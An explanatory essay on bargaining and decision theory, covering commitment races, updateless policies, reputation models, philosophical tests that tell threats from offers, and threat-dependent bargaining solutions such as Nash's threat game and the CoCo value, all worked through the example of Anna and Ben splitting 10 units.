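Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to a counterpart that seems committed. He would follow the acceptance rule, which gives early commitments no advantage. He developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He is just as suspicious of the idea that whoever moves logically first gets $9, especially if this means that the agent that has computed less wins.

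Critics accept that Ben can avoid being exploited. Exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, and nobody benefits from demanding 8 from someone who never gives in. But Ben can still end up without a deal if he meets someone who committed to demanding 8 because most people yield. That commitment may have had the highest expected value when the person made it, so it wasn't necessarily stupid.

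The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma also has limits. Mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to aim for in the symmetric version, but when the parties' positions differ, several outcomes can look fair, and the parties may have to choose their policies before they know each other's. They could avoid the race if all capable agents reached the same decision procedure and expected each other to, but we can't assume this, because well-informed people still disagree about the basics of decision theory.

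Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and reports little progress. He doesn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

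### Different priors

Parties with updateless policies may still clash, because each chooses its policy by its own prior, the probabilities it assigns before making any observations. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben will refuse less than 5 whatever she does, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that she will insist on 8 whatever he does. Using the payoffs in the table, they reason as follows:

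- Anna expects 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from insisting, and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 from adapting.
- Ben expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from refusing, and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 from adapting.

So Anna insists, Ben refuses, and they get nothing. Neither has misapplied the theory. Anna would have adapted if she had thought the chance of his refusing was above 2/7, and Ben would have adapted if he had thought the chance of her insisting was above 1/3. Better information could have saved the deal, but each had decided not to let such information affect the choice.

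Anna could learn everything about Ben before deciding which information to use, but if that decision depends on what she has learned, he can still influence her through it. If it doesn't, she has already fixed her policy from her prior. She has to trade the benefit of responding to facts against the benefit of being hard to manipulate, and the balance she chooses depends on her prior.

Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn something and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. His critics agree, but they worry that the agent has to decide in advance which facts may change its behaviour and can get this wrong.

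Greater intelligence might not fix this. Getting better at Go makes it easier for a program to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable bargainers find better ways to coordinate, but also to get slightly more than their share. The outcome depends partly on how many agents start with priors that make thinking about each other seem safe, and nobody knows how common such priors would be.

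### Stones and messengers

Anna could also make herself unresponsive on purpose. People who discuss these policies use the example of a stone with a demand written on it. If Ben simply takes the best option available, a stone with a demand for $9 out of $10 gets $9, more than most thinking bargainers would get from him. Anna doesn't have to change herself, because she can send a messenger who has no authority to discuss terms. Companies do something similar when they have customer service staff turn complaints away without referring them to a manager. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) describes a manager who sends an employee to deliver a demand, with no room to negotiate and no way to report back before an agreement.

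Supporters of anti-extortion policies say, as they do about the boulder and the robot, that Ben's response should depend on why the stone is there. If Anna sent it, or turned herself into it, because she expected people in general to yield, he should treat the demand as hers, even if she had never heard of him.

He then needs evidence of where the stone came from. He can learn little from its present behaviour, because a planted stone and a natural one can behave identically. It may help to know who collects the 8 units, since a demand that benefits nobody is unlikely to be a tactic. He can also check whether people known to refuse face the same demand. If they do, the sender may have a real constraint, or may have committed without considering how anyone would respond. If only people who yield face it, someone is probably choosing targets. Idealized parties might be able to inspect Anna's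 history and find out whether she rewrote herself to gain an advantage. But if she expected an inspection, she would have had a reason to hide the change.

Suppose Ben gets 2 units whenever he yields to a stone, and a known policy of refusal would replace every planted stone with an even split. Refusing is the better policy if more than 40% of the stones he would meet if he were known to yield are planted. But he can't easily check this from experience. If his policy works, all the stones he still meets are natural, and he gives up 2 units each time he refuses, with no visible benefit.

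### Imitating stubborn people

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies a related problem in which neither bargainer can tell whether the other will ever give way. Each party has some chance of being obstinate, which means always demanding a fixed share and rejecting anything less. A flexible party chooses an obstinate type to imitate, then waits for the other side to concede. A party that reveals it is flexible ends up conceding almost at once, so flexible parties keep up the pretence.

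Waiting has a cost, because both would rather have their units sooner. Let $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ be the shares that Anna and Ben demand, and let $r_A$ be the rate at which Anna discounts the future. By waiting a little longer, she delays the share $1-\alpha_B$ that she would get by conceding, but Ben might concede first and leave her with $\alpha_A$ instead. The two considerations balance if he concedes at the rate

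$$\lambda_B = \frac{r_A(1-\alpha_B)}{\alpha_A+\alpha_B-1}$$

Suppose both parties demand 8 of the 10 units and discount the future at 10% a month. Each then concedes at a rate of about 3.3% a month. The longer one party holds out, the more likely that party is to be obstinate. If each starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate, it can take 138 months before only obstinate parties are left. A flexible party expects just 2 units, the same as from conceding immediately, and delay wastes the rest. If both demand 6 instead, the contest lasts at most 23 months and each expects 4.

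Seeming slightly more likely to be obstinate can be worth a lot. Suppose both demand 8, but Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna is obstinate, while she still thinks there is a 1% chance that he is. In equilibrium, he concedes immediately 90% of the time. Her average payoff is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, even if she is only pretending to be obstinate.

*Bargaining and reputation*, by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, tested the model in the laboratory and found that subjects did imitate the stubborn bargainers the experimenters had introduced. *Reputational Spillovers*, by Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), reports that those subjects made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the model predicts. Its own model, in which one party has a single reputation in two negotiations, shows that toughness doesn't always benefit a bargainer.

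Part of the theory supports moderate demands. A lower demand strengthens a party's position, because the other side gets more by conceding and so loses more by waiting. Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, if the obstinate types make a wide enough range of demands. Equally patient parties then get about half each. If this applied generally, a policy of asking for a fair share would have an advantage over asking for more.

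However, Sanktjohanser showed that the result depends on obstinate people being unable to choose their demands. If they can choose their initial demand but can't lower it later, flexible parties may get anything from nothing to half, even when obstinacy is extremely rare. In one equilibrium, they demand 3 units a third of the time and 8 otherwise, and each expects about 3.7. Anna chooses which demand to bind herself to, so she resembles these obstinate people more than those in the original model.

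Bargaining among idealized parties also differs from these models because Anna can't profit by pretending to be obstinate if Ben can read her mind. She has to become obstinate, and then she can't concede when she meets someone equally stubborn. Transparency makes holding out more dangerous for her, but it also makes her fully credible to anyone who is willing to adapt.

### What could favour fair policies

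Asking for half has one clear advantage over insisting on 8, because two people who refuse less than 5 can make a deal with each other. In a population of adapters, refusers and insisters who all agree that an even split is fair, insisters get 8 from adapters and nothing from anyone else. Adapters and refusers split evenly with each other and among themselves. Insisting then does better than refusing only if there are more than 5 adapters for every 3 refusers.

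However, adapters do at least as well as refusers. Both get 5 units from everyone except insisters, from whom adapters get 2 and refusers get nothing. As with other precautions against extortion, people may leave the refusing to others, and if enough of them do, insisting becomes worthwhile again. This changes if insisters can recognize refusers and offer them a fair deal, but an insister who does that is no longer ignoring other people's policies.

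Targets could cooperate to overcome this. They could agree to refuse together, share the losses, or prefer to trade with people who have refused unfair demands in the past. Supporters also expect fair-minded agents to join forces against bullies, and human societies have had some success with norms of this kind. These arguments are plausible, but supporters don't model how such a group would form or why holdouts couldn't organize too. Rewarding fair policies also requires some agreement about which policies are fair, because otherwise Anna could reward everyone who thinks she deserves 8.

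Critics of updatelessness suggest that competition over time might favour either agents who commit early or agents who adapt, and they don't claim to know which. Agents who bet everything on an early guess about others may ruin themselves, as gamblers can when they stake their whole fortune on a favourable bet. But agents who always adapt may lose most of their resources to those who don't.

*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) models negotiations in which a court can expose a bluff. Some bargainers have evidence that justifies their demand, others imitate them, and either kind can threaten to go to court. When only one party can make this threat, having the option may help or hurt a bluffer. It hurts if a party with real evidence would probably have gone to court by now, because waiting then looks suspicious. As justified demands become very rare,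 the option can only hurt the party that has it, and agreement is immediate. But if both parties can go to court quickly enough, there may also be equilibria in which the negotiation never ends. Verification could weaken holdouts who are bluffing, but it wouldn't stop someone whose commitment is real.

A party could also delay its commitments until it knows more. It might study bargaining in general without thinking in detail about what its adversaries will do. Or it might be updateless about observations but not about calculations, so that it never has a reason to stop thinking. Both proposals are safest when others adopt them too. If Anna commits while Ben is still calculating, he may conclude that he should accept 2.

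Researchers have tried to model this. In one attempt, they used a formal account of how a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics improve over time, hoping to combine learning with the benefits of being updateless, but the result strengthened the case that the trade-off is fundamental. Other, unpublished work suggests that updateless policies needn't be hard to compute and can do well in the long run. That work assumes there is little information an agent would be better off not learning, but in a commitment race the other side's commitment can be such information.

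## Telling a threat from an offer

Anna and Ben can both describe their policies as refusing to give in to threats. Ben regards Anna's demand for 8 units as a threat, and she can say the same of his refusal to accept less than 5. To follow such a policy, they need a way to recognize threats. The wording of a proposal is little help, because almost every offer comes with a refusal to trade on other terms. For example, a baker who charges $3 for a loaf won't sell it for $2.

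Ben loses good deals if he treats every demand as a threat, but people can profit from extorting him if he misses too many threats. Suppose ten people each tell him that they won't take less than 8 of 10 units. Five of them are telling the truth, because they could get 8 elsewhere. The other five would settle for an even split if he refused. Ben gets 20 units in total if he accepts every demand and 25 if he refuses them all. He would get 35 if he could tell the two groups apart.

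Philosophers have mostly studied this distinction as part of a theory of coercion, because they want to know when a victim acts freely or deserves blame. Many think coercion takes place only if the victim complies. Ben has to classify a proposal before he decides whether to comply, so he needs only the part of the theory that separates threats from offers.

### The normal course of events

In *Coercion*, Kiener traces much of the modern discussion to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Applying either definition requires a baseline, which is the outcome we compare against to decide whether the person would be worse or better off.

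Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events. People normally keep both their money and their lives, so a robber who demands one or the other is making a threat. But "expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

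Sometimes the recipient prefers what usually happens to what morality requires. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, and one day demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Morality presumably requires the supplier to sell no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so the new proposal is a threat. If the two had never done business, the same proposal would be an offer.

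Kiener notes that critics objected to giving the recipient's preference such a central role. In bargaining, relying on each party's preferred baseline can lead them to claim more in total than there is to divide. Suppose people in Anna's position usually get 6 of the 10 units, although morality requires an even split. Anna prefers the usual split as her baseline, which gives her 6, and Ben prefers the moral one, which gives him 5, so satisfying both would take 11 units.

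Nozick also required that defying the threat leave the target worse off. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on his article, gives his example of a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker says another word. The speaker loses the chance to be heard but suffers no harm, so Nozick did not count this as coercion. Anna's walking away looks similar if Ben would otherwise have had no deal, but not if he would have had 5 units.

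### Without the proposer

A merchant who raises the price of his bread leaves his regular customers worse off than they would normally be. By Nozick's baseline he is threatening them, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought he was only making a poorer offer. A second handout, *Coercion* (2026), explains that Frankfurt instead compared the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, the customers would not have had his bread at any price.

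In 1975, the philosopher Hillel Steiner put a similar comparison into symbols, which *Coercive Offers* reproduces. Let *a* be how desirable it is for the recipient to comply, *b* how desirable it is to refuse, and *n* how desirable things would have been without the proposal. Then a proposal is

- an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*
- a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*
- a "throffer", which combines the two, if *a* > *n* > *b*.

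(*Coercive Offers* objects that an offer can be unattractive, in which case *b* is greater than *a*.)

When Anna says "give me 8 or I walk away", Ben gets 2 by complying and 0 by refusing. If they would have had no deal without her demand, *n* is 0 and the demand is an offer. If they would have split the units evenly, *n* is 5 and the same demand is a threat. Ben can't tell which it is from her words or from the payoffs of complying and refusing, since these are the same in both cases.

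Frankfurt thought that withholding a benefit amounts to a threat when the proposer has the recipient "in his power". The recipient must need the benefit to avoid a serious loss of welfare and have no other ready source of it, and the proposer must demand something unfair or improper in return. A proposal with fair or generous terms can be an offer, even if it also includes a threat. Frankfurt imagined a judge who tells a convicted thief to pay $50 or go to prison for ten years. The judge is threatening the thief with prison but also offering him a bargain, because the judge could fairly have demanded much more.

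These conditions fit a monopolist selling a life-saving drug better than they fit Anna. Even if Ben badly needs a deal and can't make one with anyone else, he still has to know whether 8 is an unfair price, which is what he and Anna disagree about.

### Ranking outcomes against a default

A narrower definition of extortion, which has come up in discussions of updateless policies, uses a small game tree. Anna can leave things as they are, which leads to a default outcome *D*, or she can make a threat. Ben then surrenders (*S*) or resists. If he resists, she either carries out the threat (*C*) or drops it (*N*). This is extortion if all the following are true:

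- Anna likes *S* best.
- Anna prefers both *D* and *N* to *C*.
- Ben prefers *D* to *S*.
- Ben prefers *D* to *C*.

Anna therefore gains if Ben surrenders and loses if she has to carry out the threat. The last condition separates extortion from ordinary hard bargaining. A customer who walks out of a shop leaves the shopkeeper no worse off than if the customer had never come in, whereas a kidnapper who kills a hostage leaves the family much worse off. The definition doesn't depend on whether the demand is fair, so the organizers of a boycott can extort fair treatment from a company if the default is that people go on buying from it.

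If the default for Anna and Ben is no deal, her demand for 8 units isn't extortion, because Ben prefers the 2 he would get to the default of 0. If the default is an even split, her demand meets every condition for extortion. Anna prefers 8 to the default of 5, and 5 to the 0 she gets if she walks away. Ben prefers 5 to both the 2 he gets by surrendering and the 0 he gets by resisting.

People who disagree about whether something is extortion often disagree about the default. In a dispute over a pay cut, a union may take the company's long-standing wages as the default, while the managers point to their industry's decline and take a profitable company as the default. Even "no deal" can be an odd default. Suppose one person has all the water, another has all the food, and both will die unless they trade. Neither would choose to die, so it seems strange to measure every proposal against no deal.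 But if the default is a trade that keeps both alive, anyone who refuses to trade is making a threat.

One definition of extortion tries to avoid choosing a default. It says that Anna is extorting Ben if she knows that he would have done better by being known in advance to refuse her demand. That seems right for her demand for 8, but the definition also covers a woman who would kick and scream if someone tried to snatch her purse. A thief would do better if she knew in advance that he would snatch it regardless, because she would have less reason to resist, so by this definition she is extorting good behaviour from him. Most people would answer that she is only keeping what is hers, but that is a judgement about the default.

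### Would she do it anyway?

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the term "coercee-focused" for accounts based on how a threat changes the target's situation. Supporters of the acceptance rule look instead at the person making the threat. They count a harmful act by Anna as a threat only if she wouldn't do it when it couldn't influence Ben. By this test, a landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent is not making a threat, and neither is a bank that repossesses a house. The landlord wants a tenant who pays, and would evict this one even if no warning could change the tenant's mind.

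Nozick drew a similar line between threats and warnings. In his example, an employer announces that the business will close if the workers vote to join a union. The announcement is a threat if he would rather stay open but commits to closing to deter them, and a warning if he would prefer to close and is only telling them so. The hard case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it because he hopes to deter the vote.

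*Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge 2015) gives a legal test that settles this case. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred had it been impossible to make the threat. Otherwise it is an uncontrived warning, whatever the speaker's reasons for giving it. The employer would have closed anyway, so he is giving a warning.

Elhauge is mainly concerned with people who threaten something lawful, such as ending a business relationship, to change a contract. Suppose a supplier tells a customer that deliveries will stop unless the price goes up. If the supplier would stop deliveries even when banned from making this threat, the ban keeps the two from agreeing on a price they both prefer to no deliveries. If the supplier would continue deliveries under the ban, the customer keeps the original contract. The supplier can still propose changes that benefit both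 sides, but has to give the customer a share of the gain to get its agreement.

He argues that American contract law already follows roughly this rule. Under its official guidance, a change of terms should have an "objectively demonstrable reason", and a 17% rise in costs can be one. But if the contract already provides for a higher price when costs rise by more than 10%, the supplier has agreed what price would be enough to keep the deliveries coming, so a claim that rising costs make it impossible to continue looks contrived.

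Someone who makes a contrived threat may really carry it out. A supplier might withhold deliveries one day at a time, each day expecting the customer to give in the next. Making the threat may also put the supplier's reputation at stake, so that it would lose more by backing down than by following through. In Elhauge's view, the threat is still contrived, because the supplier would not have stopped deliveries if threats had been impossible. So even if Ben is sure that Anna will walk away, she may be making a threat rather than giving him a warning.

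In Elhauge's contract cases, the original contract shows what the parties would have done without the threat. He applies the test to new contracts too, but Anna and Ben have no earlier agreement that would show this. If someone else has offered Anna 8, she would turn down 5 whether or not this influenced Ben, so she is giving a warning. If 5 is the best she can get anywhere, her refusal is contrived.

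But Ben also prefers 2 units to none, and he turns down 2 only because his policy influences what Anna demands. By the same test, his defence against extortion is a contrived threat. If he replies that he is only protecting the 5 units that are rightfully his, he is relying on a baseline again.

### Four cases

The table applies these tests to a kidnapper who demands a ransom, a merchant who raises the price of bread, a landlord who will evict a tenant for unpaid rent, and Anna's demand for 8. The last column covers both the supporters' intention test and Elhauge's.

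| | Nozick: the normal course of events | Frankfurt: without the proposer | Ranking against a default | Would the act happen anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kidnapper** | Threat | Threat | Extortion | No, so a threat |
| **Merchant** | Threat, since customers normally pay less | Poorer offer, unless he has them in his power | Extortion if the default is the old price and he could still profit from it | Warning if he would rather keep the bread than sell at the old price; otherwise a threat |
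| **Landlord** | No threat, since eviction normally follows | Threat if we take away only the eviction; no threat if we take away the whole tenancy | Not extortion if he gains by finding a new tenant | Yes, so a warning |
| **"Give me 8 or I walk away"** | Threat if an even split is normal; refusal to trade if no deal is | Refusal to trade, unless Ben is in her power and 8 is unfair | Extortion if the default is an even split; refusal to trade if it is no deal | Threat if she would otherwise take 5; warning if she can get 8 elsewhere |

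The tests agree only about the kidnapper. The merchant is a problem for the intention test because most shops would rather lower the price a little than lose a sale. If they refuse to haggle only to make customers pay the full price, they are doing what Anna does, and someone who refused every threat of this kind could hardly buy anything.

Whether a holdout's proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. If Ben measures from the even split, he can see his refusal of Anna's terms as resisting extortion, while Anna, measuring from no deal, can see it as throwing away 2 units that he didn't have before she offered them.

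### Extortion in game theory

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) defines extortion without a baseline. In its model, players make binding commitments in a fixed order, and a player's commitment can depend on the actions of those who commit later. An extortion is a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available, given those already made.

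In one of their games, adapted here, Ben chooses top or bottom and Anna chooses left or right. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Anna plays left | Anna plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ben plays bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

Left is better for Anna whatever Ben does, so he expects left and plays top, and each gets 2. She can't improve on this by committing to left or to right outright. But suppose she commits to playing right if he plays top and left if he plays bottom. Ben now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom and Anna gets 3.

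To find such a commitment in a two-player game, the player who commits first starts with the outcome they like best. They promise to do their part if the other player cooperates, and threaten to answer any other action in whatever way hurts the other player most. If this isn't enough to secure cooperation, they try their next favourite outcome. Every extortion of this kind contains exactly one promise, backed by threats. Committing first in this way can be worse than committing second when there are three players, but Harrenstein and colleagues prove that it never is with two, which helps explain the attraction of a commitment race.

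This definition doesn't distinguish extortion from trade. An employer who promises to pay a worker for doing a job, and not to pay otherwise, is also making one promise and one threat. To tell the employer's offer apart from Anna's commitment, we need to know what would have happened without them. Anna's commitment meets the four conditions for extortion if she and Ben would each have had 2 without it, but it makes both of them better off if they would each have had 0.

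Ben also can't identify extortion by looking for punishments. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the extortioner threatens to reward someone. The extortioner tells one player to pay a fee and commits, if that player refuses, to paying a second player for choosing a particular action. The payment is large enough to make the second player switch to that action, which leaves the first player worse off.

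Suppose Ben and Carla run neighbouring cafés. Carla earns 6 if she closes for lunch and 5 if she stays open, while Ben earns 5 if she closes and 1 if she stays open. Carla therefore closes. Anna tells Ben to pay her 3, or she will give Carla 2 for staying open. If Ben refused, Carla would stay open because she would earn 7, and Ben would earn 1. He therefore pays Anna 3 and keeps 2, and Anna never has to pay Carla.

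Ramírez and colleagues call this extortion non-coercive because it involves no punishment. Most of the other tests would still classify it as a threat. Without Anna, Ben would have had 5, and Anna would have no reason to pay Carla if doing so couldn't influence Ben.

### How to game the tests

Under Nozick's test, Anna can gain by making a bad outcome normal. If she takes 3 units from Ben every month, her proposal to stop in return for 2 a month counts as an offer, because it improves on what usually happens to him. The moral baseline prevents this, but only if Anna and Ben agree that she had no right to the 3 units. Targets can exploit the test too, as when a customer who has had a discount for a year treats its end as a threat.

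A proposer can get around Frankfurt's test by doing the damage before proposing anything. Kiener describes a case from the philosopher David Zimmerman, in which an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking for another. The worker is better off than with no job offer, but worse off than with no interference at all. To apply the test properly, the worker has to know what the employer did earlier.

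Anna could also take up a habit that Ben dislikes, then ask him to pay her to stop. Suppose Smith watches television, Jones strongly disapproves, and Smith asks Jones for a fee to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* cites a philosopher, Gorr, who accepts that this would be coercive. That judgment seems harsh if Smith simply enjoys television, but not if Smith bought the set in the hope of a fee.

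Negotiators can shift the default by presenting harm as something they can't control. They may say that their army will be hard to restrain once it arrives, or that their president is unpredictable and needs a concession. If the other side believes this, the negotiator seems to be helping prevent a disaster rather than threatening to cause one.

Anna can try to get past the intention test by arranging to want the harmful act, for instance by making a bet like the house buyer's or by changing her own preferences. Walking away then benefits her. Supporters of the test and Elhauge would ask why she made the arrangement, as with the planted stone. If she made it only to put pressure on Ben, her threat is still contrived.

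But sometimes nobody made such a choice. Suppose photographers sometimes catch adulterous couples on film and sell them the pictures. A photographer who was taking pictures of something else might claim that the price is a reasonable fee for suppressing the pictures. If photographers who avoid the places where such couples meet earn too little and change jobs, only those who like working there will remain. None of them set out to blackmail anyone, so examining their motives would not reveal that they would be out of business if couples never paid.

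A couple could instead consider whether fewer photographers would be there if everyone knew that couples refused to pay. This test fits the logic of an updateless policy, but it only shows whether refusal would change people's behaviour, not whether they are doing anything wrong. The owner of the purse would also resist less if everyone knew that thieves ignored resistance, even though resisting a thief isn't wrong.

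### When both refuse to give in

If Anna and Ben both use no deal as their baseline, neither sees a refusal to trade as a threat, so a policy of refusing threats does nothing to stop a holdout. If both use an even split, they agree that a demand for 8 would be extortion, and Anna has no reason to make it if she knows Ben will refuse. The policy is most damaging when their baselines differ.

Each then sees the other's claim as extortion, as the two AI systems that used different bargaining solutions did. If both strictly refuse extortion, they get nothing, and each concludes that the other made a threat and carried it out.

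This could happen often. Suppose each person feels entitled to between 4 and 6 units, with every amount equally likely and the two claims independent. Their claims add up to more than 10 half the time, and strict refusal then prevents a deal. If self-serving bias raises each claim by half a unit, they fail to reach a deal seven times out of eight. If it raises each claim by a whole unit, they almost never reach one.

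Bargainers who disagree about what counts as a threat can end up with something worse than no deal if they answer threats with counter-threats. Ben threatens to harm Anna unless she withdraws her demand, she threatens something worse unless he withdraws his threat, and each believes the other started it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders assumed that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while Soviet leaders assumed that a country was entitled to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Two governments that held these views and never gave in to threats would have had no peaceful way out.

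Anna and Ben could avoid this by agreeing on a baseline before they bargain. It might not matter much which one they chose, since people can adjust their plans to almost any rule they know in advance. But Anna has a reason to hold out over the baseline too, because using an even split as the baseline would protect Ben from her demand for 8, while using no deal wouldn't.

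## What happens when no agreement is reached, with two parties and with many

Anna and Ben may agree on what counts as a threat and still fail to agree on a division, so each has to consider what the other will do without a deal. So far we have mostly assumed that they do nothing, which leaves both with 0. But if Anna can leave Ben with less than 0 when there is no deal, the usual ways of dividing a surplus give her more of it, even if she never harms him.

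### The reward for a worse disagreement point

When the parties can transfer units freely, the Nash bargaining solution gives each of them their payoff at the disagreement point plus half of what they gain together by agreeing. If those payoffs are $d_A$ and $d_B$, Anna's share of 10 units is

$$d_A + \frac{10-d_A-d_B}{2} = 5 + \frac{d_A-d_B}{2}$$

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Anna and Ben each get 5. Suppose Anna commits to a fallback, an action she will take if there is no deal, which lowers her payoff by 1 unit and Ben's by 5. The disagreement point moves to (−1, −5). Agreeing now gains them 16 units in total instead of 10, so each gets 8 more than at the disagreement point, and Anna ends up with 7 and Ben with 3.

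The split depends only on the difference between the two no-agreement payoffs. A threat benefits Anna whenever carrying it out would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her, and each further unit of harm to him gets her another half a unit. Her share can exceed the 10 units being divided. If her threat would take 25 units from Ben and still only 1 from her, she would get 17 and he would get −7, which means he would give her all 10 units plus 7 of his own to avoid the threat.

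The formula also doesn't depend on how the disagreement point came about. Anna gets 7 units whether she inherited her fallback by accident or prepared it to get the extra 2.

### Contests in threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations that involve threats. Each party first declares a threat that it will carry out if negotiations break down, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The parties then cooperate to reach an efficient outcome and share the gains fairly. Each party chooses its threat knowing how that choice will affect its share.

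With transferable units, Anna therefore wants to make $d_A - d_B$ as large as possible, and Ben wants to make it as small as possible. Suppose Ben can prepare a threat that, if carried out, would lower his payoff by 2 and hers by 3. If both prepare their threats, the disagreement point is (−4, −7), and Anna gets 6.5 and Ben 3.5. His threat wins him back half a unit. It also increases their combined loss from a breakdown, which would now leave them 21 units worse off than a deal, compared with 10 if neither had made a threat.

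The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value uses the same idea. The parties cooperate to earn the largest possible total, and compete over the difference between their payoffs. Each gets half the total, plus or minus half the competition's value. In this example, the payoffs are 5 ± 1.5, so one party gets 6.5 and the other gets 3.5.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, finds the CoCo value's results acceptable when two hot-dog sellers compete for places to sell. In richer settings, though, the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. If Anna discovers something she could do at no cost to herself that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not doing it.

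The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a list of attractive conditions, so getting a different result means giving one up. Diffractor gives up the condition that having more options never leaves a party worse off. To see what this condition does, suppose Anna's harshest threat were her only option. A sensible Ben would then settle for the CoCo value. Under the condition, restoring Anna's other options can't reduce her share, so she gets at least her CoCo value in the original game too. The same argument applies to Ben, so both get exactly the CoCo value.

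Diffractor objects that Ben might well pay someone whom nature had locked into harming him, but refuse to pay someone who could have done otherwise. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well in Chicken, because other drivers swerve. If the car had a wheel, the others would ask that driver to swerve too. An extra option can therefore make a party worse off, so the condition fails. Supporters of the acceptance rule treat a boulder and a planted stone differently for much the same reason.

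### Fallbacks chosen for their own sake

Diffractor instead proposes accepting only fallbacks that each party would want to follow if bargaining failed. The disagreement point must then be an equilibrium, in which each fallback is the best response to the other. The parties split any further gains equally. Anna's threat fails this test because she would lose 1 unit by carrying it out, whatever Ben did, so without a deal she would rather do nothing. Ben's threat fails too, so the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and they split the gains evenly.

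Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can base their actions on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither would gain by departing from its assigned action. Parties who can coordinate on a deal can presumably coordinate on a fallback. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium.

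Diffractor admits two large defects in the proposal, one of which is that most games have many such equilibria, with no obvious way to choose a fair one. In the game of Chicken where each party either insists on 8 or yields, Anna insisting while Ben yields is an equilibrium, and its payoffs of 8 and 2 use up all 10 units. If the parties take it as their fallback, nothing is left to split and Anna keeps 8. If they take the reverse equilibrium, she gets 2, and if they toss a coin between the two, each expects 5. Anna no longer has a reason to threaten harm, but she has a strong reason to hold out over which equilibrium becomes the fallback. The CoCo value, despite its faults, gives an even split here, because the parties have equal power to hurt each other.

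The other defect appears with three or more parties. The Shapley value, a common method for larger groups, gives each party the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. This requires knowing what each group could get on its own, which depends on what the parties outside it do. The CoCo value assumes that everyone outside a group unites against it. With equilibrium fallbacks, it isn't clear whether to treat the outsiders as a single opponent or as separate parties.

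A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, based on updateless decision theory. Diffractor doubts extreme threats because a party would regret them if bargaining failed. But an updateless party chooses a whole policy in advance, and that policy may include a fallback it would regret, just as a driver may decide in advance to go straight if no agreement is reached. So if Ben can keep to a refusal that leaves him with fewer units, Anna can do the same with a threat. The commenter also noted that equilibrium fallbacks reward people for changing their preferences before bargaining. For example, if Anna came to enjoy harming Ben, harming him would be her best response.

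Another suggestion in the comments was to use what would really happen if bargaining failed as the disagreement point. This would keep the disagreement point accurate, but nobody sees the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoid. Diffractor describes the whole problem as open.

### Three parties and 12 units

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have 12 units to share, and all regard 4 each as fair. Any of them can block a deal, and if one does, everyone gets nothing. Anna demands 6 and offers the others 3 each.

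By the acceptance rule, Anna's demand no longer benefits her once the chance of a deal falls below 4/6, or 2/3. That limit applies to Ben and Carla both accepting. If each of them calculates it and rolls a separate die, both accept only 2/3 × 2/3 of the time, or about 44%. Anna then averages 2.67 units, far less than is needed to deter her, and the others average 1.33 each when they could have had almost 2.

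The waste grows with the number of people who must accept. The table keeps the overall limit at two thirds and shows what happens if each person applies that limit separately. It also shows the higher individual limit that would produce the right result.

| People who must accept | Chance of a deal if each applies 2/3 | Individual limit that gives 2/3 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 82% |
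| 5 | 13% | 92% |
| 10 | 2% | 96% |

Ben and Carla can solve this by sharing one die roll. They can also roll separately and each accept just under 82% of the time, but then each has to know what the other is doing. If Ben accepts 82% of the time and Carla always accepts, Anna averages 4.9 units, so she gains from her demand.

Ben and Carla each have little reason to leave it to the other to refuse, because if either refuses, both lose 3 units. Anna could change that by offering Ben 4 and Carla 2. Ben would have no complaint about his own share, but he would lose his 4 units whenever Carla refused hers, so he might well press her to accept.

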